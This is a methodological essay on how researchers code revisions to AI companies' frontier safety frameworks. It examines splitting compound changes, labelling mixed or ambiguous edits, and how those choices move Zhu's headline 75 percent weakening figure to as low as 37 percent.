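By contrast, splitting a commitment into several rows usually raises the rate. A changelog might state that a developer "raised the security required for models that accelerate AI research". A coder might accept this line as identifying the change if all of Anthropic's changes to the research threshold are in one row. But if each of the four material parts has its own row, the line identifies only RD-d and not the other three.

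Finer rows also give long passages more weight. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy lists access controls, software supply chain security, monitoring, staffing and existing guidance under one heading of its ASL-3 security standard. Another developer might cover the same measures by promising to "follow industry security standards". If both dropped these protections, a coder with fine rows could record five losses for Anthropic and one for the other developer, making Anthropic look worse because it had published more detail.

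This modestly affects Zhu's finding about direction. Anthropic accounts for 117 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (38 percent), partly because Zhu traced two of its large revisions and partly because the earlier texts contained 73 and 69 commitments, compared with 17 in Naver's. Of Anthropic's 117 changes, 103 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The table shows the corresponding share for each developer, calculated from Zhu's counts.

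| Developer | Changes to existing commitments | Weakened, removed or relocated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 117 | 88% |
| xAI | 66 | 65% |
| Google DeepMind | 39 | 59% |
| OpenAI | 32 | 94% |
| Meta | 24 | 46% |
| Naver | 15 | 73% |
| Microsoft | 13 | 69% |
| All changes together | 306 | 75% |
| Average of the seven developers | | 71% |

Giving each developer equal weight lowers the share only from 75 to 71 percent, so the finding does not depend on Anthropic's long documents. Those documents could matter more in a study that split every compound change, because detailed text can be split in more places.

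The level of detail in the old text also affects how many commitments appear to be new. Naver's 2024 framework is publicly available in English only as a summary page, and Zhu warns that comparing it with version 2.0 overcounts additions. A practice the summary left out looks like a new commitment when it appears in the full text of version 2.0.

Splitting can also make a result look more certain. Zhu's 64 percent has a margin of about plus or minus 5 percentage points. If coders split every change into four parts with the same code, the usual formula would shrink the margin to about 2.4 points without any new information. The shared identifier prevents this by letting a statistician treat the parts as one cluster. It also lets coders count each part as a fraction. The four material parts of Anthropic's change would count as a quarter each, so the change would add half a weakening and half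 a strengthening, and count no more than any other row. But fractions do not correct for one developer writing more than another, and they treat the missing reference to representative tasks as equal to a higher minimum for security.

### Single measures in migration law

Migration researchers have faced a similar problem, because one immigration law can admit more people from some groups and fewer from others. The International Migration Institute's *DEMIG POLICY* database tracks more than 6,500 policy changes in 45 countries, mostly from 1945 to 2013. *Compiling and coding migration policies* describes how coders split policy packages into their components, classify each component by policy type and target group, and then record whether it made the existing rules more or less restrictive.

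Suppose a law makes it easier for foreign engineers to get work permits but harder for them to bring their parents. The law's direction is mixed if it is coded as a single entry. Splitting it by target group produces two entries that are not hard to code, a less restrictive measure for skilled workers and a more restrictive one for family members.

The *DEMIG POLICY codebook* also distinguishes areas of policy. Border and land control includes surveillance, detention and penalties for fraud. Legal entry and stay includes permits and regularisations (grants of legal status to people already in the country). A law that expanded detention and offered a regularisation would contain measures in two areas, even if both concerned irregular migrants.

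This method cannot help when a measure is both more and less restrictive for one group in one area. Suppose a government replaces a first-come, first-served quota for skilled workers with a points test. Some people who would have got a place under the quota fail the test, and others who would have applied too late now get in. The change affects only one target group, so it cannot be split further by group, and its direction is still unclear. The Vienna research institute wiiw, which used DEMIG's approach for a later database, describes judging restrictiveness as one of the main challenges because the concept has to fit very different national histories.

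Peracchi, in an overview of migration data, lists the codes as +1 for more restrictive, −1 for less restrictive, and 0. If coders used 0 for the points test, readers of the totals could not tell it from a measure that had no effect. DEMIG also grades the size of each change as major, mid-level, minor or fine-tuning. Recording size separately would suit safety frameworks because it would stop a small edit from counting as much as a new ban. It would not settle whether the points test was more or less restrictive, and coders could disagree about size too.

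For a safety framework, the nearest equivalent of a target group is a kind of model. Anthropic's old threshold, for example, can be split into models that automate junior research work and models that accelerate progress. Researchers can describe the circumstances of people affected by a migration law without using the law's own categories, but developers often define groups of models by the thresholds they are revising. Coders should therefore define the groups by what the models can do. If they used Anthropic's labels, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 would both look new in version 2.1, and coders could not compare them with version 2.0.

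The International Migration Institute warns that its DEMIG data can show how policies have changed, but not which country has the more restrictive policy overall. Counts of framework changes have the same limit, so Anthropic's many weakened commitments do not show that its framework is weaker than one that started with fewer promises.

### When to split

- **Split** if the developer could have adopted each part alone and the value of each part depends little on the others. Anthropic's changes to security and safety cases in version 2.1 are an example.
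- **Keep one row** if a part makes no sense without the rest, as with Meta's validation requirement under an absolute ban. If the row still moves both ways, it needs a label for changes that remain ambiguous.
- **Report both** if the parts could stand alone but change each other's value, like a trigger and its safeguard, or if one part replaces another. Give the totals with the original rows and with the parts, and do not treat a gain and a loss as cancelling out.

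## Labels for changes that remain ambiguous

Some changes still have no single direction after a coder splits compound changes into separate rows. They may strengthen the framework in some ways and weaken it in others, use wording too vague to classify, or depend on a disputed reading of the old text. The coder can count such a change as weakened and flag it, put it in a separate category, make one net judgment, enter a code for each of two readings, or pick a direction anyway and rate their confidence in it. Each rule loses different information and can bias a study's results.

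### Counting mixed changes as weakened

Zhu's codebook defines a commitment as "strengthened" if at least one of its dimensions, such as scope or threshold, has moved towards a greater obligation, and as "weakened" if at least one has moved the other way. Meta's change for High-risk models, from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", fits both definitions. Zhu codes any commitment that moves both ways as weakened and adds the flag "MIX".

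The size and number of the movements make no difference, so a commitment that became much stricter in five dimensions and slightly looser in the sixth would still count as weakened. The rule also applies only within a single commitment. Anthropic's exchange of a pause for Risk Reports is therefore not flagged, because the losses and gains are in separate rows. The rule does not cover indeterminate changes or contested baselines either. Google's loss of "2x" is coded simply as "weakened", which makes it look as clear-cut as Microsoft's move from six-monthly to yearly reviews.

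Zhu flagged 54 (18 percent) of the 306 material changes to existing commitments. Comparing Zhu's totals with and without the flagged changes shows that 53 of them count as weakenings and one as a strengthening, which the rule should have prevented.

Zhu does not explain the choice of tie-breaker, but the study's design suggests a practical reason. Zhu also checks whether the developer's account disclosed each change in the direction coded, which is hard to judge when a change has two directions. Caution is another argument for the tie-breaker, because a gain in one part of a promise may not help the people who relied on another part. For example, an outside tester who loses access to a developer's models gains nothing from a stricter internal test.

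The obvious objection to Zhu's rule is that a study of whether frameworks are weakening should not count every unclear change as a weakening. Suppose a developer makes a mixed edit and later reverses it exactly. Under the rule, both edits count as weakenings, even though the framework is back where it started. Or suppose 40 percent of all changes are clear tightenings, 40 percent are clear loosenings and 20 percent are mixed. The rule would then classify 60 percent of changes as weakenings, even though there is no overall trend.

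Zhu guards against this by publishing the number of flags for each version pair and by recalculating the main result without the flagged changes. Weakenings remain a clear majority. The objection has more force against another of Zhu's findings, that on the strict standard, developers' accounts failed to identify 70 percent of weakenings but only 52 percent of strengthenings. If a developer announces the gain in a mixed change and leaves out the loss, the change counts as an unidentified weakening under Zhu's rule, but would count as an identified strengthening under the opposite tie-breaker. Zhu does not repeat this comparison without the flagged changes, so some of the gap may come from the rule.

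The tie-breaker was one of six clarifications that Zhu adopted after the first pass of coding. Coders often discover ties only when they start work, but a rule that favours one answer is more convincing if the researcher sets it before seeing any codes.

### Agreement between coders

Zhu measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders agree on everything and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If coders disagree on 6 percent of rows and would disagree on 60 percent by chance, alpha is 1 − 0.06 ÷ 0.60 = 0.9.

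For the outcome codes, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.90 to 0.91 among three repeat runs of the first pass, and 0.91 to 0.92 between those runs and the final codes. Two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, each coded a sample of fifty rows and reached 0.92. These figures are well above 0.667, which Krippendorff accepts as enough for tentative conclusions. Agreement was lower on the 249 difficult rows where a repeat run had disagreed with Zhu. Fresh copies of the first-pass model recoded these rows without seeing the existing codes, and alpha was 0.78.

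However, we can learn little about the flag from these figures, because a coder who considers a change plainly weaker and one who considers it mixed both enter "weakened" and count as agreeing. Zhu gives no separate figure for the flag. The closest evidence is that the final review changed five flags, compared with 54 in the finished data. This doesn't suggest that the flagging was chaotic, but it doesn't measure agreement between coders.

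All the independent coders were language models from the same family, and the repeat runs used the same model as the first pass. These models may read vague promises in similar ways, so their agreement shows that the codebook gives consistent results with them but doesn't show that the codes are right. Zhu has released the fifty-row sample for human coders, but it would be a poor test of the flag because fifty rows drawn at random from 710 would include only about four flagged changes. A better test would have two people code all 54 flagged changes mixed in with a similar number of unflagged ones.

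### A category of its own

With a separate label such as "mixed", a coder can record both an ambiguous edit and its reversal without counting either as a weakening.

Economists who study bank regulation have a similar label. The *MacroPrudential Policies Evaluation Database* (Budnik and Kleibl, 2018) is a European Central Bank record of policies meant to keep the whole financial system stable, such as capital requirements and lending standards. Over 90 experts from national central banks and supervisory authorities helped complete its questionnaire. The database labels each action as a loosening, a tightening or ambiguous in impact, according to *Macroprudential Policy, Monetary Policy, and Euro Zone Bank Risk* (Meuleman and Vander Vennet, 2022). For example, a regulator that raised the capital banks must hold against mortgages but lowered it for business loans might enter "ambiguous".

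Researchers who use the database treat the ambiguous actions differently. Meuleman and Vander Vennet count them as 0 in their index, a choice they call conservative. Fernández-Gallardo and Payá (2023), in *Macroprudential Policy in the Euro Area*, also use 0, the value they give to a month with no action. Ćehajić and Košak (2021), in *Tightening and Loosening of Macroprudential Policy, Its Effects on Credit Growth*, leave ambiguous actions out to capture the direction of policy accurately.

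Counting an action as 0 or leaving it out gives the same total in an index that adds up scores, but different results in a study that reports shares, as Zhu's does. If five changes loosen a framework, three tighten it and two are ambiguous, loosenings make up 50 percent of all changes but 62.5 percent of the unambiguous ones. A study with a separate category for ambiguous changes therefore has to state whether its denominator includes them.

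Counting ambiguous actions as 0 also hides their size. In an earlier version of their paper, Fernandez-Gallardo and Paya (2020) count a new policy instrument as 1 if it tightens and −1 if it loosens, and a change in the level of an existing instrument as 0.25 or −0.25. A new instrument with an ambiguous impact counts as 0, so a major policy of unclear direction does not change the index. The original label is still in the database, so another researcher can give it a different value.

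For safety frameworks, the main risk of a separate category is that it can make losses look neutral. Coders can use it to avoid hard decisions, and a developer could exploit it by pairing each loss with a small gain. Suppose a developer cuts its tests from monthly to yearly but promises to publish a summary of each one. A coder who records both changes in one row would label it "mixed" because of the summaries, although most readers would see a large loss.

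A single "ambiguous" label would also mix up problems that need different evidence, so the codebook should keep "mixed", "indeterminate" and "contested baseline" apart.

### One net judgment

A net judgment handles token gains better than a separate category does. If a developer ends its outside audits but promises to keep the old audit reports for ten years, a coder who knows the field can enter "weakened" with little doubt. Most readers also want a net judgment, since they usually ask whether a framework became stronger or weaker.

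A net code depends on the coder's weights but doesn't show them. For Anthropic's version 3.0, it would depend largely on whether the coder thinks the company would ever have paused. The coder's opinion of the company could therefore bias the code in either direction. Coders can make this bias easier to detect by writing down what would change their answer.

Fixing the weights before comparing the versions limits the coder's freedom. Stelling and colleagues assess each framework against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. They keep the method fixed so that they can score a revised framework the same way, and the difference between the two weighted averages gives a net direction. If one criterion falls from 50 to 25 percent and another of equal weight rises from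 0 to 25, the changes cancel out. Small changes may not register, since the steps in the middle of the scale are 25 points wide.

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the assessment, so Stelling and colleagues rescored the criteria affected. In February 2025 xAI's draft had committed the company to external red-team testing of its safeguards. The August version dropped this commitment, which lowered three scores. xAI also replaced "would" with "may" in several places, which lowered four scores, including two of the same three. In Google DeepMind's revision, by contrast, the vaguer wording on monitoring after release and the optional updates to safety cases together lowered a single score, for monitoring whether safeguards still work. The number of lower scores is therefore a poor guide to the number of weakened commitments.

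The researchers' tables of these changes list only losses and do not give the size of each. Zhu found ten strengthened commitments in xAI's revision and seven in Google DeepMind's, so readers cannot determine the net direction of either revision from the tables alone.

A fixed rubric can also produce a clear result that measures something slightly different from what the coder wants to know. Google made several capability definitions less precise, including the one that lost "2x", and Stelling and colleagues lowered its scores for defining thresholds and risk tolerance. A coder comparing what the two texts require would label the loss of the number indeterminate, but the score falls because the rubric rewards specific thresholds, whatever their level. If Google had changed "2x" to "10x", it might have kept its score despite a far laxer threshold. The researchers acknowledge that a developer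 can satisfy their criteria with thresholds that are too high. A lower score is therefore better evidence that a framework became vaguer than that it demands less.

Stelling and colleagues warn that without changelogs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakened commitments. They add that this matters most when a revision comes close to an important decision about releasing a model. But a change can be both a legitimate adaptation and a weakening, so a developer's explanation helps a coder decide the change's direction only if it shows how the developer will apply the new wording or how it applied the old. For example, Google could settle most of the doubt about its threshold by explaining how large an acceleration it now considers substantial.

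### Two codes for two readings

A coder who cannot know how a developer will use vague wording can enter two codes. The good-faith code assumes the developer does what a reader relying on the words would expect. The least-demanding code assumes the developer does the least the wording allows. If "test every three months" becomes "test regularly", the good-faith code might be "retained", because readers would expect testing to continue about as often. The least-demanding code would be "weakened", and the difference between the two codes shows how much the promise now depends on trust in the developer.

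The coder has to apply the same reading to both versions. Taking the old text at its strongest and the new text at its weakest would make almost any rewording look like a loosening.

Even with this precaution, the least-demanding code can be more lenient than the good-faith code. If "test before deployment" becomes "test before external deployment", the least-demanding code is "retained", because the old text could already be read as covering only external deployment, while the good-faith code may be "weakened". The least-demanding code tends to overstate losses when the new text is vague and understate them when the old text was vague.

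Two codes don't help much when a mixed change is clearly worded, because both readings lead to the same two requirements. They also take more work, and the good-faith code depends on a guess about what readers would expect. A study that uses both should report agreement between coders separately for each code.

### A direction with a confidence grade

The remaining option is to choose a direction every time and record how sure the coder is. This keeps every change in the totals and lets researchers give doubtful codes less weight or check them more carefully. Zhu's first pass recorded the model's confidence in each row as a whole rather than in direction alone. Confidence was high for 271 rows, medium for 319 and low for 120. Zhu then individually reviewed every low-confidence row with a material change.

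Global Trade Alert, which monitors governments' trade policies, labels measures by colour. Red marks measures that almost certainly discriminate against foreign firms, amber marks those that probably do, and green marks liberalising measures. Amber expresses less confidence than red about the same direction of change, so it would not be a good label for a measure that clearly helped some foreign firms and clearly hurt others.

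The same problem affects confidence grades for safety frameworks. "Weakened, low confidence" suggests that more evidence might settle the direction, but a coder may be certain that a change both strengthens and weakens the framework. That coder would have to give the same grade as one who found the text confusing. Coders forced to choose a direction may also pick the one they expected to find, and the uncertainty is lost when someone quotes the totals without the grades.

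### Five rules applied to three changes

The table applies each rule to changes described in earlier sections. Google's entry covers only the removal of "2x" and the baseline years, not the removal of "can". Anthropic's entry covers only the second baseline that version 3.4 added to the automated research threshold. The first row gives Zhu's codes for Google and Meta. Zhu did not trace Anthropic's change, so the row gives the most likely code for it.

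| Rule | Google's research threshold | Meta's rule for High-risk models | Anthropic's second baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, with a flag if mixed | Weakened, no flag | Weakened, flagged | Weakened, no flag |
| Separate categories | Indeterminate | Mixed | Contested baseline |
| One net judgment | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened |
| Good-faith code | Retained | Weakened | Weakened |
| Least-demanding code | Weakened | Strengthened | Retained |
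| Forced choice with confidence | Weakened, low | Weakened, low | Weakened, medium |

Those sections give the reasons for the net judgments. For Meta, the loss of a ban was given more weight than the new duty to validate safeguards.

Neither change counts as a loss under the reading that is least demanding of the developer. Meta's least-demanding code is "strengthened" because, if the old text already allowed release after mitigation, the duty to validate safeguards only adds a requirement. Anthropic's is "retained" because "acceleration" may always have excluded a steady pace.

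Three of the rules label all three changes "weakened", which hides that each is ambiguous for a different reason. A shared dataset should therefore record the kind of ambiguity in one column and a provisional direction, with a confidence grade, in another. Anyone could then apply Zhu's rule by counting every mixed change as weakened, or the economists' rule by counting it as 0. Coders could add good-faith and least-demanding codes for the indeterminate and contested rows, where the extra work is most useful.

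Zhu's rule is reasonable for finding losses that developers did not disclose, because it keeps every possible loss on the list. It is less suitable for measuring whether frameworks are getting weaker, since the tie-breaker settles part of that question in advance.

### A model codebook entry

This entry defines "mixed" for a codebook that also contains "indeterminate" and "contested baseline".

| Field | Entry |
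|---|---|
| Label | Mixed |
| Definition | A material change to one commitment after which each version permits something that the other forbids. |
| Inclusion test | First split the change if its parts can stand alone and their values depend little on each other. Then write down one realistic course of action that breaks only the old text and one that breaks only the new text. If either exists only on one reading of vague new wording, use "indeterminate". If either exists only on one reading of the old text, use "contested baseline". If one does not exist at all, the change is not mixed. |
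| Also record | Both courses of action, the direction the coder leans towards, and high, medium or low confidence in it. |
| Positive case | xAI replaced a limit on dishonesty, under 1 in 2 on the MASK test, with its own decision on whether each risk is acceptable. Deploying a model that lies in 55 percent of cases, but whose risks xAI has judged acceptable, breaks only the old text. Deploying a model that lies in 30 percent of cases, but whose skill at disabling its monitoring xAI has judged unacceptable, breaks only the new text. Code: mixed, leaning weakened, medium confidence. |
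| Near miss | Microsoft replaced a discussion of its framework "every six months" with one "at least every twelve months". The words "at least" look like a gain. Holding a discussion every nine months breaks only the old text, but no schedule breaks only the new text, because anyone who meets the six-month interval also meets the twelve-month one. Code: weakened. |

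## How the labelling rule alters the overall result

Zhu found that 75 percent of material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. To get this figure, Zhu counted mixed changes as weakened and left new commitments out of the total. Reversing both choices lowers the figure to 37 percent, even if the interpretation of every passage stays the same.

### From 75 percent to 37 percent

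Zhu coded 306 material changes to existing commitments and classed 230 of them as loosenings, which gives 230 ÷ 306 = 0.75. The 230 include 53 of the 54 changes flagged as mixed, so 177 are clear loosenings. There are three other ways to treat the mixed changes:

- Leaving them out of both numbers gives 177 ÷ 252 = 0.70.
- Counting each one as half a loosening gives (177 + 27) ÷ 306 = 0.67.
- Counting them all as tightenings gives 177 ÷ 306 = 0.58.

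The revisions also added 173 new commitments. Counting these as tightenings raises the total from Zhu's 306 changes to 479 but doesn't change the number of loosenings.

| Treatment of mixed changes | Existing commitments only | New commitments counted as tightenings |
|---|---|---|
| Loosenings (Zhu's rule) | 230 of 306 (75%) | 230 of 479 (48%) |
| Left out | 177 of 252 (70%) | 177 of 425 (42%) |
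| Half a loosening each | 204 of 306 (67%) | 204 of 479 (43%) |
| Tightenings | 177 of 306 (58%) | 177 of 479 (37%) |

Zhu reports the 75 and 70 percent. The other six figures are calculations from Zhu's published counts.

Including additions lowers Zhu's figure by 27 percentage points, while the most favourable treatment of mixed changes lowers it by 17. Additions have the larger effect only because there are so many of them. Relabelling one mixed change has about twice the effect of including one new commitment, because it removes a loosening instead of just enlarging the total.

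Both choices affect the overall result more than who does the coding. On a sample of fifty rows, the weakening share was 85 percent under Zhu's own codes, and 78 and 77 percent under the codes from the two AI models that Zhu used as second coders.

The published counts differ by one. Zhu's table of version pairs lists 230 loosenings and 77 tightenings, which makes 307 changes, not 306. The extra change is in Google DeepMind's revision from 2.0 to 3.0, where that table lists 24 changes to existing commitments and another table lists 23. One tightening may have entered the coding sheet as a new row, because the 536 commitments traced from older versions and the 173 additions total 709, one fewer than the sheet's 710 rows. The discrepancy changes each of these percentages by less than half a point.

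The 75 percent is the share of materially changed commitments that were loosened, not the share of all commitments. Of the 536 older commitments, 230 (43 percent) were loosened, 76 (14 percent) were tightened, and 230 did not materially change.

### The weight of a new commitment

Whether to include additions depends on the question. Someone who relied on the old promises and wants to know what happened to them can leave additions out. But an assessment of whether a framework now requires more of its developer has to include additions, because a new duty rules out conduct that the old text allowed.

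Loosenings would still be the majority in Zhu's headline result without the rule that counts removing a commitment against a developer but doesn't count adding one in its favour. In the eight revisions that came with an account, 148 surviving commitments became weaker and 54 became stronger, so loosenings are 73 percent of the changes even when removals, relocations and additions are left out.

A new commitment can be worth more than an ordinary tightening if it fills a serious gap, and the frameworks have many gaps. Stelling and colleagues gave the median framework 18 percent on their criteria. All twelve developers scored zero on whether they promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Anthropic's version 3.0 later gave external reviewers freedom to publish, but because this strengthens no earlier promise, Anthropic gets no credit for it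 in Zhu's 75 percent figure.

Many additions deserve less weight, though. A new sentence can count as an addition even if it requires very little, like Anthropic's promise in version 3.1 to "strongly consider" pausing. Other additions partly replace something the developer removed, as Anthropic's Risk Reports do. Zhu acknowledges that the count of nine additions for Naver is too high.

The law may also account for some of the growth. California's act and the EU Code now influence what a framework has to contain, and 121 of the 173 additions came in revisions published after the act took effect in January 2026. If additions count as tightenings, the weakening share falls from 58 percent before that date to 41 percent after it, while Zhu's measure falls only from 78 to 72 percent. Adding a duty that the law already imposes may change a framework's text without changing what the developer does.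 But Meta contributed 57 of the later additions, so the timing is weak evidence that developers in general were responding to the law.

Meta's revision is also the reason loosenings lose their majority when additions count. Without Meta, their share is 219 of 398, or 55 percent. Removing any other developer leaves it below half.

An addition can also count as a fraction *a* of a tightening, rather than as a full one or not at all. Loosenings then remain the majority under Zhu's rule as long as *a* is below 0.89. The break-even point falls to 0.59 if mixed changes count as half a loosening, and to 0.28 if they all count as tightenings. Full weight seems too generous because some additions are weak promises or replacements, and zero weight is too harsh. At a weight of one half, loosenings would still be the majority unless most of the mixed changes were tightenings.

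### Bounds for unknown labels

A researcher does not have to choose one treatment of ambiguous changes. Let L be the number of clear loosenings, T the number of clear tightenings and U the number of changes whose direction is unknown. The share of loosenings then lies between

lower bound = L ÷ (L + T + U)

and

upper bound = (L + U) ÷ (L + T + U).

The lower bound treats every unknown change as a tightening, and the upper bound treats every one as a loosening. The distance between them is U ÷ (L + T + U), which is just the share of unknown changes. With Zhu's counts, L is 177, T is 75 and U is 54, so the share lies between 0.58 and 0.75. (The upper bound uses 231 loosenings, one more than Zhu's count, because one flagged change is coded as strengthened.)

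Economists use the same calculation when survey answers are missing. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls the results "worst case bounds" because they assume nothing about the missing answers. A missing answer exists even though it wasn't recorded, whereas a mixed change may have no correct direction. The bounds still hold because they cover every way of assigning a direction to each change.

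Stronger assumptions about the mixed changes narrow the range. If at least half of them are loosenings on balance, the lower bound rises to 67 percent. Leaving the mixed changes out gives the same result as assuming that 70 percent of them are loosenings, the same proportion as among the clear changes.

The range of 58 to 75 percent reflects how mixed changes are labelled, not sampling error. Zhu gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 70 to 80 percent for the headline figure, which describes how far chance might have moved the result if the process behind these revisions had run again. More revisions would narrow that interval, but they would not narrow the range if 18 percent of the new changes were also mixed. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) makes this distinction between statistical imprecision and problems that persist however large the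 sample becomes.

*Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) distinguishes a region of ignorance, which comes from what cannot be determined from the data, from the further uncertainty due to sampling. Applying Zhu's interval formula to each bound and taking the outermost values combines both, and gives a range of 52 to 80 percent for the share of loosenings. Loosenings are a narrow majority at the bottom of that range. The true range is probably wider, because the formula treats changes within one revision as independent when they are related.

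The calculation also assumes that the 54 flagged changes are the only ambiguous ones, but Zhu's flag covers only mixed changes and misses some of those. If 24 of the 177 clear loosenings (fewer than one in seven) were also ambiguous, the lower bound would fall to exactly 50 percent. However, that bound counts all 78 ambiguous changes as tightenings, which is hard to believe when so many of the examples lean towards loosening. If each ambiguous change counts as half a loosening, 102 of the clear loosenings would have to be ambiguous to remove the majority.

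### Comparing developers and revisions

The revisions differ widely, which the pooled figure does not show. In the next table, the second column uses Zhu's measure, the third includes commitments that did not change, and the fourth counts additions as tightenings. The last column gives the number of loosenings that would have to be relabelled as tightenings for the share in the second column to fall to half or less. The table omits two small xAI revisions, which made one and four changes to existing commitments.

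| Revision | Loosenings among changes | Loosenings among all old commitments | Loosenings with additions | Relabelled changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 94% | 73% | 71% | 14 of 30 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 93% | 81% | 65% | 26 of 56 |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 82% | 64% | 59% | 19 of 47 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 74% | 52% | 53% | 6 of 17 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 73% | 65% | 46% | 4 of 11 |
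| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 71% | 50% | 55% | 7 of 24 |
| Microsoft, 1 to second edition | 69% | 23% | 43% | 3 of 9 |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 63% | 40% | 50% | 4 of 17 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 46% | 22% | 14% | No majority |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 38% | 15% | 22% | No majority |

The contrast between the top and bottom of the table does not depend on the labelling rule. OpenAI strengthened only two existing commitments, and Anthropic's version 3.0 only four. For OpenAI's share of loosenings to fall below Meta's, 16 of its 30 loosenings would have to be relabelled as tightenings while all of Meta's stayed the same. Meta and Google DeepMind's version 3.1 are unlikely to end up with a majority of loosenings under another rule, because Zhu's rule already counts mixed changes as loosenings.

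The results for the revisions in the middle are less secure. Across the whole study, 23 percent of loosenings carry the mixed flag. xAI's August 2025 revision would lose its weakening majority if almost exactly that share of its loosenings were ambiguous and counted as tightenings, and Microsoft's would lose its majority if three of its nine were. Zhu's published flag counts for each pair can be compared with these thresholds, but they are minimums because other kinds of ambiguity would add to them. Nine of the twelve revisions have a weakening majority, including one of the small xAI revisions. There are too few flagged changes to overturn all nine, and at least two would keep their majority however the flags were distributed.

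Including unchanged commitments also changes the ranking. Loosenings make up 69 percent of Microsoft's changes and 46 percent of Meta's. But Microsoft left most of its old commitments unchanged, so the two companies loosened nearly the same share of their old commitments, 23 and 22 percent. Anthropic's version 3.0 moves to the top of the ranking, with the largest share loosened, because it left only nine of 69 commitments without a material change.

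### Why a count does not settle net safety

None of these percentages can show whether frameworks have become safer, even if every label is right, because a count gives a removed pause commitment the same weight as a new reporting requirement.

A count of changes also leaves out promises that a developer never made. Stelling and colleagues gave the AI company Cohere the lowest score of the twelve frameworks, 8 percent, and Anthropic the highest, 34 percent. Cohere has published only one version, so it has no loosenings, while Anthropic has more than any other developer in Zhu's study. Five of the twelve developers have no loosenings because they have never published a second version.

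A company's grade for overall conduct can also stay the same when its framework changes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic an overall grade of C-plus, the same as the previous winter, although Anthropic had released version 3.0 of its framework in between. That grade covers much more than the framework, including current harms and information sharing. Experts judging a company and coders counting its edits can therefore reach very different impressions without either making a mistake, and the unchanged grade does not show that the revision was harmless.

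A commitment coded "retained" may still protect people less than it used to, because risk can grow while a framework's wording stays the same. Stelling and colleagues point out that new attack methods can make existing safeguards inadequate even if the model's capabilities don't change.

### What a study should report

Manski uses the term "dueling certitudes" for contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions. Framework revisions could easily produce a similar dispute, with a critic citing 75 percent and a company citing 37 percent from the same coding sheet. A study can help prevent this by publishing the range along with the assumptions at each end. For Zhu's data, the main result could read:

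Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 54 (18 percent) were mixed. Loosenings make up 58 percent of the 306 if the mixed changes are excluded from the loosenings, and 75 percent if they are included. Counting 173 new commitments as tightenings lowers these shares to 37 and 48 percent.

Zhu's abstract gives only the 75 percent figure, which covers "traced changes". A reader who doesn't know that this term excludes additions could think the figure covers everything the developers changed.

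The study should also publish L, T, U and the number of additions for each revision, so that readers can apply other weights and see whether one large document largely determines the result. It should include indeterminate changes and contested baselines in U along with mixed changes, and report a separate count for each of the three, so that researchers can narrow the range if later evidence settles some of them.
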